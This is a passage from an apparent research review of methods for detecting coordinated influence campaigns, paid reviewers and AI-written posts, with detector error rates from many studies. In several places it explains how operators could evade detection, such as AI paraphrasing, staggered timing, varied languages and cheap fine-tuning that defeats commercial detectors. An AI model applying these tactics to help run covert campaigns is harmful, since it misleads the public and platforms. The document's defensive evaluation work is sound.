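A personhood check has the same gap, because the account holder and the operator make their deal elsewhere. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, sellers ask reviewers to buy the product first so that their reviews carry the tag. Goldstein and colleagues raised the possibility that operators might want a personhood badge for the same kind of credibility.

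Overgoor and colleagues estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified-purchase tag is part of a structure that strongly suggests coordinated recruitment, compared with nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. The tag is therefore somewhat useful, but one in eight is a lot for something that shoppers take as reassurance.

Personhood verification could strengthen the network method. If Ana had three Amazon accounts and reviewed one product from each, her reviews would not link the products. A strict limit of one account per person would make her do every job from the same account, so her reviews would link the products. This would work only within one service, because nobody can match her pseudonyms across sites.

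Amazon has also acted against the places where sellers recruit, which doesn't require judging individual reviewers. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* reports that Amazon sued moderators of the Facebook groups and that Facebook then took groups down.

### The same error rates when recruits are rare

The Weibo, Instagram and Amazon studies tested their detectors on samples with many guilty cases. The table applies their error rates to the earlier example of a platform where 500 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to recruits.

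| Study and target | Compared with | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision at one in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all paid workers | Active Weibo users | 96.6% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, over 100 tasks | Active Weibo users | 98.9% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Wang and colleagues, over 100 tasks, strict setting | Active Weibo users | 92% | Under 0.1% | Over 31% |
| Weerasinghe and colleagues, posts from comment pods | Posts by similar users | 87% | 14% | 0.3% |
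| He and colleagues, review buyers, all measures | Competing products | 83.2% | 11.9% | 0.3% |

Only the strict setting would give human reviewers a workable list, and it works because the most active workers behave so differently from everyone else. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy held up in uneven samples, but their most uneven sample had one worker for every ten ordinary users, 200 times the rate assumed here.

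The Amazon row understates the detector's precision on Amazon, where paid reviews are common. If one product in ten bought reviews, the precision would be about 44%. The 11.9% also seems to overstate how often the detector would flag an average product. When He and colleagues ran it on the Home and Kitchen category, it flagged at most about 3,200 of the 65,000 products, or 5%, since 70% of the flagged products fell into two groups totaling 2,200 products. The 11.9% may be high because close competitors are harder than most products to distinguish from those with paid reviews, and some of them may have been buying reviews too.

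He and colleagues warn against banning sellers on this evidence. A seller could buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned, so they recommend pushing suspected products down the search results instead. A political operator could frame an opponent the same way, by hiring people to praise them.

### South Korea's intelligence agents on Twitter

In 2012, a presidential election year, agents of South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) were covertly directed to post on Twitter under false identities as ordinary citizens. Researchers call a campaign that imitates a grassroots movement astroturfing. Investigations into the agency later exposed many of the accounts, which gave researchers a confirmed list to study.

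Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, sorted the agency's accounts by the days they tweeted between June and December 2012. The accounts fell into four groups, and those within a group tended to be active on the same days, which ordinary citizens who merely share an opinion have no reason to do.

The researchers also looked for "co-tweeting", in which several accounts post the same text at the same time. In *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (GESIS, 2019), which summarizes their work on eight campaigns, they write that a single account may reveal little and that the real hints come from a group of accounts.

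*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) traces these patterns to the campaign's bureaucracy and to what economists call a principal–agent problem. The person who orders the posts wants them to be convincing but can't easily check how much effort went into each one, so the employee, who wants to finish, copies and pastes. Moldova's recruits did the same when they submitted old material as new work.

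Before chatbots, people who put little effort into their posts left evidence of it in the text. Now the easiest way to produce 20 posts is to ask a chatbot for 20 versions, which look as if 20 people had each written one with care. The days on which people post can still reveal coordination, because they depend on schedules and instructions, and a chatbot doesn't change when the instructions arrive. An operator would have to stagger those days on purpose, as Moldova's curators did between regions.

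### Ready-made tweets in India

In the Indian case, real people mostly posted their own political views, and the organisers stayed largely in the background. For *Trend Alert*, Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021) joined 664 public WhatsApp groups that supported Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which won the 2019 general election. They found messages announcing 75 campaigns to push a hashtag onto Twitter's trending list.

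One of these messages called on a group's 250 members to tweet #ModiMeinHaiDum, which praises Modi's strength, at 9 a.m. on 19 March. It linked to a "tweet bank", a Google document with 100 ready-made tweets. Use of the hashtag surged about ten minutes early. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 of the prepared tweets. The hashtag was trending across India by 9:30 and stayed on the trending list for eight hours.

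On average, only 141 users copied from the tweet bank in each campaign, but 69 of the 75 hashtags reached the national list, usually after about 5,000 tweets in half an hour. Much of that volume came from other users' retweets and genuine conversation. News outlets picked up 32 of the campaigns. Limiting each person to one account would have done little to hinder organisers who needed so few volunteers.

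Jakesch and colleagues then used repeated text to look for campaigns that they had not seen announced. In all 75 known campaigns, more than 20% of the original tweets repeated one another. For comparison, almost none of the hashtags for India's 50 largest cities, such as #mumbai, passed 20%. Among other hashtags that known participants had used, 1,131 passed this threshold and looked coordinated. Raising the threshold to 35% reduced the number to 624.

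AI rewriting would probably defeat this method. The organisers asked supporters not to copy the tweets word for word, but many did, or changed only a word or some punctuation. An app that gave each volunteer a different version would end the repetition without extra work for anyone. The hashtag and timing would still reveal a campaign that aims to trend, because a topic trends only if many people use the same tag at about the same time.

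### Fans, unions and party volunteers

Fans, unionists and campaigners who coordinate openly are the hardest people to tell apart from an operator's recruits, because they trigger the same detection signals. Most of these studies did not test their methods on such people.

Wang and colleagues compared paid workers with Weibo users in general. A fan club would probably post in suspicious bursts, but its conversation would look much less suspicious, because fans talk to one another and the hired workers mostly didn't. This difference might distinguish fans from paid workers quite well, but nobody has checked, and an operator can order recruits to comment on one another's posts.

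Weerasinghe and colleagues made sure that their comparison posts were about as popular as the pod posts, so popularity alone would not cause their detector to flag a post. The posts it wrongly flagged tended to have many comments full of general praise. Fans also write such comments, so genuine admiration might cause a false alarm.

He and colleagues distinguish fake reviews from "incentivized" ones, in which the reviewer discloses that the seller offered a free or discounted product. Their comparison group consisted of competing products, so the test doesn't show whether the method would flag a seller who openly sends samples to a small circle of reviewers. It probably would, because it detects a small shared pool of reviewers whether or not they disclose anything.

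For the South Korean campaign, the distinction between employees and people who post out of conviction rests on theory. Employees have bosses, schedules and a reason to cut corners, which the others mostly lack. This reasoning applies better to a crowd of individual citizens than to a union, which has its own organisers and schedules.

Only Jakesch and colleagues studied people whose support was probably sincere, and they didn't use a formula to separate these people from paid posters. Their 20% threshold detects any kind of coordination, so it would also flag a charity whose supporters paste in a ready-made message. They argued that participation was voluntary because they found no sign of payment and most participants joined only one or two campaigns, fewer than the researchers would expect of paid posters. The 3% who joined more than five campaigns wrote 21% of the copied tweets. Of the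 50 most active accounts, 40 were politicians' official accounts or declared a link to the party or to the RSS, an allied Hindu nationalist organisation.

The organisers were much less open than the volunteers, who hid very little. WhatsApp identified the organisers only by phone numbers, and the best proof of the party's involvement is that users could post the prepared tweets from 42 of the 75 campaigns through Modi's official app. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that the campaigns were neither a grassroots movement nor the usual kind of astroturfing, which seems right.

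Twitter's decisions show how difficult the line is to apply. In 2020 it suspended accounts of people whom Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign had hired to post its messages. It had earlier shut down an app that the Patriot Journalist Network, an American conservative group, used to post prepared tweets by a method close to the Indian one. But by August 2020, Jakesch and colleagues had seen no significant action against the Indian participants.

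How often somebody takes part is therefore a poor test by itself, because it separates casual supporters from committed ones, and the committed ones may be unpaid. What they promote is better evidence. The Amazon method works because no ordinary interest explains why the same strangers all want a garlic press, a dog lead and a phone stand. The same reasoning exposes a poster for hire who praises a mayor one week and a betting company the next, particularly if 50 others make the same switch. But someone who works for a single party posts the same articles and slogans as thousands of sincere supporters, so their choice of topics gives no such clue.

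Researchers could use the method they already use for recruits to measure how often detectors wrongly flag members of legitimate groups. With the members' consent, a team could join the chat groups of a union or a fan club, note which accounts post when the organisers ask, and count how many of them a detector trained on hired posters would flag. The false positive rates published so far were measured mostly on people who had no reason to coordinate.

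## Coordination detectors tested on past takedowns

Most research on detecting influence operations begins with a platform's list of accounts it has removed. Researchers train a program on some of these accounts, mix the rest with ordinary users' accounts and count how many of the removed accounts the program finds. The studies of Weibo, Instagram and Amazon instead began with a job site or a chat group and traced its members to their accounts.

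Twitter published most of these takedown lists before the supply of data shrank. They are good evidence of covert direction because Twitter linked the accounts to governments. However, they contain few people posting as themselves, the posts predate ChatGPT, and no account holder had to pass a personhood check. The lists are still useful here because some of the tests don't depend on wording, which is what a chatbot changes.

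### From shared links to a cluster

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described the method that most of these programs use in some form. It assumes that people who act independently seldom do the same unusual things, so accounts that keep doing them together need an explanation. The steps are:

1. Choose a trace, which is a kind of activity that investigators can compare across accounts. It might be the links an account shares, the posts it reposts, its wording or the minutes when it posts.
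2. Drop accounts with too little activity, since two people who have each reposted one thing may match by accident. For reposts, Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten.
3. Discount popular items. A common weight is w = log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the item.
4. Score each pair of accounts. The usual score, cosine similarity, adds up w² for the items both accounts shared and divides the total by the product of the two accounts' "lengths". An account's length is the square root of the sum of w² over everything it shared, so it grows with volume.
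5. Keep only the unusual ties, for example the highest-scoring 0.5%.
6. Read off the clusters, which are the groups of accounts that the remaining ties connect.

Suppose 1,000 accounts have posted about a planned dam. Half shared the same newspaper article, and half shared the same television report. With base-10 logarithms, the article and the report each have a weight of 0.3. Only ten accounts shared each post on an obscure blog, so each post has a weight of 2.

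- Dan shared the newspaper article and the blog's posts on costs and flooding.
- Eva shared the newspaper article and the blog's posts on costs, flooding and corruption.
- Filip shared the newspaper article, the television report and a fishing club's page that only ten accounts shared.

| Pair | Score without the popularity discount | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dan and Eva | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Dan and Filip | 0.33 | 0.02 |
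| Eva and Filip | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Dan and Eva's discounted score is (0.09 + 4 + 4) / (2.84 × 3.48) = 0.82. Filip's ties to them almost disappear because the newspaper article is the only item he has in common with them. Dividing by length lowers the scores of accounts that share a lot, so someone who shared 100 of these rare items, including Dan's two blog posts, would score only 0.14 with him.

With a cut-off of 0.5, only the tie between Dan and Eva remains. They might be working from the same task list, or they might both subscribe to the blog's newsletter. If 60 accounts formed such a cluster, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but a popular newsletter would still be a possible one. The calculation doesn't use wording, so the tie would be the same if a chatbot had written each of them a different comment to go with the links.

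### Hashtags under reworded posts

Pacheco and colleagues tested five traces of coordination on different Twitter datasets. The case closest to laundering is in their data from the 2018 US midterm elections. They expected operators to paraphrase messages with a language model but probably keep the same hashtags, since hashtags determine who sees a post. They therefore linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day.

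On 22 October 2018 this method found 32 groups. The largest had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The app posted paraphrased text on its users' behalf, so the accounts probably belonged to real people who had signed up for it. The method grouped them even though their tweets were worded differently. The campaign wasn't obviously covert, though.

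Moldova's curators would have made this method much less useful when they moved their recruits to generic tags.

Another test compared images about the Hong Kong protests by colour, which let it match pictures that had been cropped or brightened. It found 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. A third test looked for accounts that had posted in the same half-hours, to expose people talking up cryptocurrencies before selling them. It found some, but much of the synchronised posting came from spam and advertising, so timing alone was a poor guide to this scheme.

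Pacheco and colleagues also checked whether the coordinated accounts looked automated. In two of the three datasets they could check, most of these accounts had scores typical of humans, so removing every bot would have left many of the groups largely intact. They had no list of guilty accounts to test against, so they judged samples by hand, and they stress that their method cannot reveal intent or authenticity.

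### Five traces on the same campaigns

Twitter's lists of removed accounts let researchers measure how often such methods were right. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets from operations in six countries (they combined Egypt and the United Arab Emirates) and compared the removed accounts with users who had tweeted the same hashtags in the same periods. They first tested the thresholds that earlier researchers had chosen without such lists, then adjusted them to get the best results.

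| Trace | AUC with earlier thresholds | AUC with the best thresholds | Dependence on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 | None |
| Retweeting the same posts | 0.55 | 0.69 | None |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 | Hashtags only |
| Quickly retweeting the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 | None |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | Complete |

The text comparison was no better than guessing even before operators had chatbots. It measured similarity of meaning, and people arguing about the same topic often say similar things. AI rewriting would therefore do little to reduce its accuracy. Luceri and colleagues also looked at synchronised posting times but left them out because they helped little in finding the operators.

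No single trace worked everywhere. Links connected 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while shared retweets connected 94% of the Cuban accounts and 59% of the Russian ones. Luceri and colleagues therefore joined two accounts if any of the five traces tied them together. They also gave more weight to accounts with ties to many other well-connected accounts, whereas earlier methods looked for very strong ties between two accounts. The new weighting raised precision on single traces by an average of 0.42 while catching about the same share of operators. On the combined network, it reached an AUC of 0.83.

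A classifier trained on the combined network did better, with an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. When the researchers put all the countries together, the classifier caught 70% of the operators at a precision of 0.95. Given the number of accounts in the data, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ordinary users. On the imaginary platform with 500 recruits among 1,000,000 accounts, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 350 recruits and about 2,200 innocent people, a precision of about 14%. Human reviewers could work through a list of that size, but this estimate assumes that recruits would behave like the accounts Twitter caught.

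### Sequences of actions without any text

In *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022) ignored the content of posts, including links and hashtags, and recorded only what an account did and how others responded. At each step an account could post, retweet, interact with someone or stay silent, and it could receive a retweet, a reply or mention, or nothing. Silence with no response leaves no record, so 11 of the 12 combinations remain.

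One detector used an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to classify 200-step stretches of an account's activity. An account's "Troll Score" was the share of its stretches that the network classified as a troll's, meaning a human operator working for a state. The data, from the 2016 US election, covered 342 Internet Research Agency accounts and 1,981 ordinary users. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91.

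Including responses raised the AUC for individual stretches from about 0.82 to about 0.99. Most trolls kept posting and retweeting regardless of the response they got, while ordinary users more often joined conversations.

A recruit with real friends would be harder to catch. About 6% of the trolls belonged to a group of accounts that replied to and mentioned other people, and 60% of these trolls had a Troll Score below 0.8, compared with about 20% of the other trolls. A paid poster who also chats with relatives would probably look more like the first group. The Troll Score also covers an account's whole history, so a month of paid posts could have little effect on the score of someone who has used the account for years.

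Two older methods that used the text did better than the Troll Score, with AUCs of 0.998 and 0.997. Ezzeddine and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes that Russian speakers make in English, which a chatbot can now correct. When they tested the methods on accounts from several countries' operations discussing the 2020 US election, the Troll Score's AUC was 0.80, and the text methods still reached 0.98 and 0.97. The argument that behaviour is harder to disguise than language is reasonable, but their data include no AI-rewritten campaigns to test it.

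### A graph model with and without the posts

*IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2024) combines text with ties between accounts in a graph neural network, which classifies each account partly by the accounts connected to it. It adds a numerical summary of each account's text to the five combined traces that Luceri and colleagues used.

The studies report results as F1, which is high only if both precision and recall, the share of operator accounts that the detector catches, are high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for operators and the F1 for ordinary users, so a detector can't score well by labeling every account an ordinary user. IOHunter's average macro-F1 was 0.96 across operations from six countries.

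To see what each kind of information contributed, the researchers removed one at a time.

| Country | Full model | Without text | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Cuba | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Russia | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Venezuela | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Iran | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| China | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

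On average, the model lost about eight points without the text. This is only a rough guide to how much AI rewriting could hurt it. The loss could be smaller, because a reworded post usually keeps its topic and political side, which the model can still use. It could also be larger, because a model trained on old wording might do worse on reworded posts than one that never relied on wording. The version without text also depends partly on wording, because similar wording is one of the traces behind the ties.

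In all these tests, the model had trained on other accounts from the same operations. Minici and colleagues also left one country's operations out of training. The average macro-F1 fell to 0.79, with scores ranging from 0.91 for Venezuela to 0.58 for China. Only 3.3% of the accounts in the Chinese data belonged to the operation, so labelling every account as outside it would have scored about 0.49. Training on just 0.1% of the left-out country's labelled training data raised the average slightly, to 0.83.

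Two 2025 studies also suggest that text-based detection has limits on unfamiliar operations. *X-Troll* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.65 for a language-based detector with no examples of the campaign, and 0.72 with five. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) tested networks linking users whose text was similar in meaning on one Iranian and one Chinese operation. It reports that their performance levelled off well below that of a method that tracked how users' behaviour changed over time.

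### Where the labels come from

Testing a detector on Twitter's lists measures how well it reproduces Twitter's decisions. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company knows exactly how it made those decisions. If Twitter found some operators because they retweeted one another, a detector that looks for shared retweets would do well on them. It might do much worse on operators that Twitter found some other way, or missed.

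*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) may count some government-run accounts that Twitter missed as innocent, because it defined ordinary tweets about Black Lives Matter from June 2016 as those still on the platform in July 2023. The rule also leaves out ordinary people who deleted their tweets or lost their accounts for reasons unrelated to influence operations during those seven years, and some of them may have been the hardest to distinguish from operators.

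*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely useful collection. It covers 26 campaigns and, for comparison, includes more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time. These accounts are a much better comparison group than random users, because a detector can't succeed just by flagging accounts that post about politics. But like the studies of hired posters, the collection isn't designed to include fans, unions or party volunteers.

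*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that detection got worse when the test included legitimate communities the model hadn't seen, and also when it included new campaigns.

In the Chinese data that Luceri and colleagues used, the removed accounts also had far more tweets than the comparison accounts, about 2,700 each compared with about 46. An account with thousands of tweets has far more chances to post the same link as another account, and popularity discounts may not fully correct for this. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) counts at most 100 posts a day from each operator's account to reduce a similar bias.

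The proportion of removed accounts also varies widely between datasets. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) built a retweet network for each campaign from the public data and kept only the largest connected part. One Russian network had 7 removed accounts among 10,141, while a Spanish one had 140 among 275. A detector's precision would therefore differ greatly between the two, and an average over campaigns would hide the difference.

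### Scores on an unfamiliar campaign

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, November 2026) gives the clearest measurements of how much accuracy detectors lose when the actor, meaning the government or agency behind a campaign, changes between training and testing. It used 20 campaigns that Twitter had released, with comparison accounts matched by both topic and volume of activity. Detectors trained and tested on the same actor had an average F1 between 0.84 and 0.92. When they were tested on a different actor, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.55. Guessing would score about 0.5, because the test sets had equal numbers of campaign and comparison accounts.

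They then trained existing detectors on 12 campaigns and tested them on others that were progressively less familiar.

| Detector | What it uses | Familiar campaigns | Known actor, later period | New actor | New actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Totals of account activity | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BERT | Text only | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Propagation RNN | How posts spread | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
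| Luceri and colleagues' combined network | Ties between accounts | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter | Ties and text | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

All five detectors scored well on familiar campaigns, within nine points of each other. On a new actor in a later period, the best and worst were 35 points apart. The random forest scored 0.37, close to the 0.33 it would get by labelling everyone innocent. BERT, a language model that Tian and Rizoiu trained to classify the posts, did better than the propagation method on familiar campaigns but worse on every unfamiliar one.

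Detection based on ties between accounts held up best, probably because two accounts can share an unusual link in any language and on any subject. Ignoring wording isn't enough by itself, though, since the random forest also ignored it and did worst. Comparing accounts with one another seems to matter more, but this requires data on many of an operation's accounts at once, while a text classifier can judge a single account.

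Old training data is another problem. Tian and Rizoiu trained one detector on campaigns up to 2020 and tested it on 2021, and it scored 0.74. When they left 2020 out of the training data, it scored 0.55. Anyone who trains a detector on the same archive in late 2026 faces a gap of more than five years between the training data and current campaigns, and operators have started using chatbots in that time. Tian and Rizoiu's own detector, which they trained against simulated operators, held up better than the others.

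The detector's hardest case was an operation by Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. When set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary users and run on complete lists of removed accounts, it caught 90% of the Internet Research Agency's accounts in the 2018 release and 93% of the Chinese ones from 2019, but only 42% of the GRU's. At the GRU error rates, on the platform with 500 recruits, about 210 of the roughly 100,000 flagged accounts would belong to recruits, a precision of 0.2%.

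The GRU accounts posted 87% of their tweets through Twitter's ordinary web client or web app, not a scheduling tool. Only 14% of their tweets were retweets, and their most popular posts were original reports, including one from Syria. One would expect the same pattern from a person writing about the news at a computer. Recruits who write or film their own posts would produce few of the fast retweets that many detectors look for, and AI has made original posts easier to produce.

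The researchers also devised a way to predict which operations a detector would struggle with, by comparing the emotions, timing and types of posts in two groups of accounts. Detectors generally did worse when the groups differed more, but they also did poorly on the GRU accounts, which were the most similar to the Internet Research Agency's. A detector can therefore miss an operation even when the accounts' general posting habits look familiar.

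### Elections without an answer key

During an election, investigators don't yet have a platform's list of removed accounts. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) examines posts about the US presidential race from May and June 2024, drawn from 178,379 accounts on X, 15,537 Telegram channels, and 6,137 Facebook pages and groups.

They compared links both within and between platforms. They included only accounts that had shared at least ten different links, and they ignored very common and very rare links. They then raised two thresholds together, one for the strength of ties and one for how well connected accounts were, until only dense clusters remained. They compared wording only within each platform, because Telegram chats and Facebook posts differ too much in length and style, and only between posts from roughly the same day.

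Cinus and colleagues found accounts that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media on both Telegram and X. Comparing platforms this way could help in a case like Moldova's, where recruits had to post on both TikTok and Facebook. But the Facebook data covered only public pages and groups, so it would have missed recruits posting from their personal profiles. The method also relies on shared links, and a recruit who uploads a video to each platform may not share any.

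They also ran an AI-text detector over the posts. Coordinated actors used AI-written text significantly more than other users on Telegram, but less on Facebook. AI text on its own is therefore a poor sign of coordination, at least in these data. This is one of the few studies here that include AI-written posts, but it can't show whether an operator was directing the accounts.

*Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) describes a similar search on X from May to July. The search found a network promoting right-leaning stories through AI-generated images, repetitive messages and imitation websites. Links that the accounts had in common exposed the network despite its AI-generated images. An operator could avoid this by giving each account a different website, but that takes more work and sends fewer readers to each site.

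*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, May 2026) focuses on groups of messages. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 353,223 records from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities about events such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They scored each source for limited vocabulary, sudden bursts of posts, repeated phrases and similar meaning.

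The pro-Russian channel Intel Slava ranked first for four of the six events, with scores between 0.45 and 0.60. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, ranked last for all six, even though its posts were very similar in meaning. It posts in Russian, so it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. An operator could therefore lower its score by having recruits post in different languages.

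Three of the four measures depend on the posts' meaning or wording. A chatbot could vary the vocabulary and remove repeated phrases, but the posts would still come in bursts and, if they kept to one message, would still have similar meanings. The study can't test this because it doesn't identify which posts AI wrote. It uses "synthetic" for a pattern of coordinated messages, whoever wrote them. It also doesn't examine individual posters, and four of its six events have no Reddit data.

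### Real people in the data

Twitter removed the accounts on its lists under rules against manipulation through multiple accounts, fake accounts or automation. The lists therefore consist mostly of invented identities, such as the Internet Research Agency's political commentators and local news outlets. Most of the comparison accounts probably belong to real people, but their holders didn't have to prove it.

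The datasets that cover everyone discussing an event differ in that they probably include many genuine accounts, such as the Backfire Trump users and many of the accounts in the 2024 election data. Di Marco and colleagues also used 11.3 million tweets about Britain's 2019 general election, which earlier researchers had gathered partly through hashtags such as #VoteLabour and #VoteConservative. The accounts labelled coordinated in that dataset are those that behaved most alike, so many may belong to enthusiastic party supporters. Di Marco and colleagues describe them only as coordinated, because the data don't show whether the accounts are authentic.

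## Tests of AI-text detectors on short posts

An AI-text detector needs only one post, so it might catch AI text posted through a real person's account even when that account has no visible tie to any other. But researchers have mostly tested these detectors on essays and articles, while a political comment may be only 30 words long. In the tests on short posts, researchers generated nearly all of the AI text themselves, and no test included an operator or a verified account holder.

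### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model estimates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) was, given the tokens before it. The detector averages these values and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. Chatbots choose likely words more often than people do, so their text tends to score higher. The log-likelihood detector uses this average directly. Binoculars compares scores from two models, because text on some subjects looks unpredictable whoever wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT compares the actual words with others that a model might have chosen. None of these detectors needs to be trained on examples of human and machine text.

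A trained classifier needs examples of both human and AI-written text. It learns whatever distinguishes them, which might be vocabulary, rhythm or frequent emojis. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, works this way. Classifiers usually outperform probability scores on text that resembles their training data but can do badly on other text.

Other detectors look for a watermark that the chatbot's maker has put in the text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens for each new token, based on the previous one, and the model slightly favors green tokens. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens, which should make up about half of a human's text and more than half of the model's.

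All three methods add up small clues, and a 30-word English post provides few of them because it has only about 40 tokens. Anyone could have written a post such as "They promised us cheaper electricity and we got higher bills", with or without a chatbot.

### Error rates by length

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens to a probability score as the text gets shorter. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so a passage a quarter as long has twice the error. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human passages of 200 tokens. On human passages of n tokens, its false positive rate is

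1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/200))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 1% above it. At 50 tokens the square root is 0.5 and the rate is 12%. At 10 tokens it is 30%.

The formula assumes that human text gets the same average score at every length. This was true of Binoculars, and a threshold meant to flag 5% of human text flagged 29% of ten-token passages. With log-likelihood, short human passages scored lower than long ones, probably because the model had little context to predict from, so the equivalent threshold flagged only 1% of them and missed almost all of the machine text.

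Janga and Zhan propose setting a separate threshold for each text length. This kept the false positive rate at about 5%, but the detectors then caught little of the AI-written text.

| Length in tokens | Binoculars caught | Log-likelihood caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

On a 30-word post, Binoculars would catch roughly one AI text in five while wrongly flagging one human text in 20. The test passages came from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, and two fairly small models wrote the machine versions, so the figures for political posts could differ. Janga and Zhan estimate that a log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI texts. They recommend that detectors give no verdict when a text is too short for an informative result.

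Text length also affects trained classifiers. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a classifier at its default setting wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts in Kazakh. Training on shorter examples and setting thresholds by length reduced this to 1.3%, and the classifier still caught 67.3% of the machine-written excerpts. This is much better than the results from probability scores, but the classifier was trained for the purpose.

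*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows why a detector's catch rate means little without its false positive rate. At a 1% threshold, cutting texts to 50 words reduced Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate from 72% to 32%. A classifier called RADAR appeared to improve, from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts at that threshold.

### Tweets from a fine-tuned model

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (*When Detection Fails*, 2025) came closest to copying what an operator would do. They took 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on disputed subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and had GPT-4o and three other models write tweets on the same subjects. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets, which cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took from ten minutes to about three hours.

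The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Humans wrote half of the tweets in each test, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier had the unrealistic advantage of training on tweets that the same model had written in the same way.

| How GPT-4o wrote the tweet | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's catch rate at 1% false positives | GPTZero's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a topic and a stance | 99.9% | 100% | 94.5% |
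| Rewording a human tweet | 90.0% | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Ten versions of a human tweet | 86.7% | 28.7% | 62.3% |
| From a topic and a stance, after fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets | 71.6% | 12.9% | 49.4% |

The Moldovan curators told their recruits to reword supplied posts, and a central office would ask a model for ten versions. Even without fine-tuning, tweets produced in either way were much harder to detect than tweets written from scratch. GPTZero, a commercial detector that Dawkins and colleagues used as sold, did no better than chance on tweets from fine-tuned models. With the false positive rate held to 1%, none of the four ready-made detectors they tried caught more than 5% of these tweets.

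Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets averaged 210 characters, compared with 140 for human tweets, and had far more emojis. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences, and the models relearned to swear about as often as people do. A classifier trained on tweets from a closely related model, with the same base but fine-tuned on fewer example tweets, was 69% accurate on the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets, compared with 72% for one trained on GPT-4o's own tweets.

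Dawkins and colleagues deleted links and mentions before testing because the models were bad at inventing them. Leaving them in would have raised the classifier's accuracy on the hardest tweets to 79%, but an operator could easily add real links, so the lower accuracy without them seems fairer. The models date from 2024, and all the text was in English.

A later test is more encouraging. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two open-weight models impersonate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. The models received a description of each user and, in some runs, that user's replies in similar threads. The best classifier trained on these imitations had an AUC of 0.92 on messages under 50 characters, 0.98 on those between 50 and 150, and 0.99 on longer ones. Binoculars had AUCs of 0.62, 0.67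 and 0.78, respectively.

But these classifiers had trained on output from the same two models. On an older collection of tweets by real AI-run accounts, which was new to every detector tested, the best AUC for a single tweet was 0.72. Messages were also harder to detect when they came from the larger of the two models or when the model had access to the user's past replies.

### Commercial detectors and practised readers

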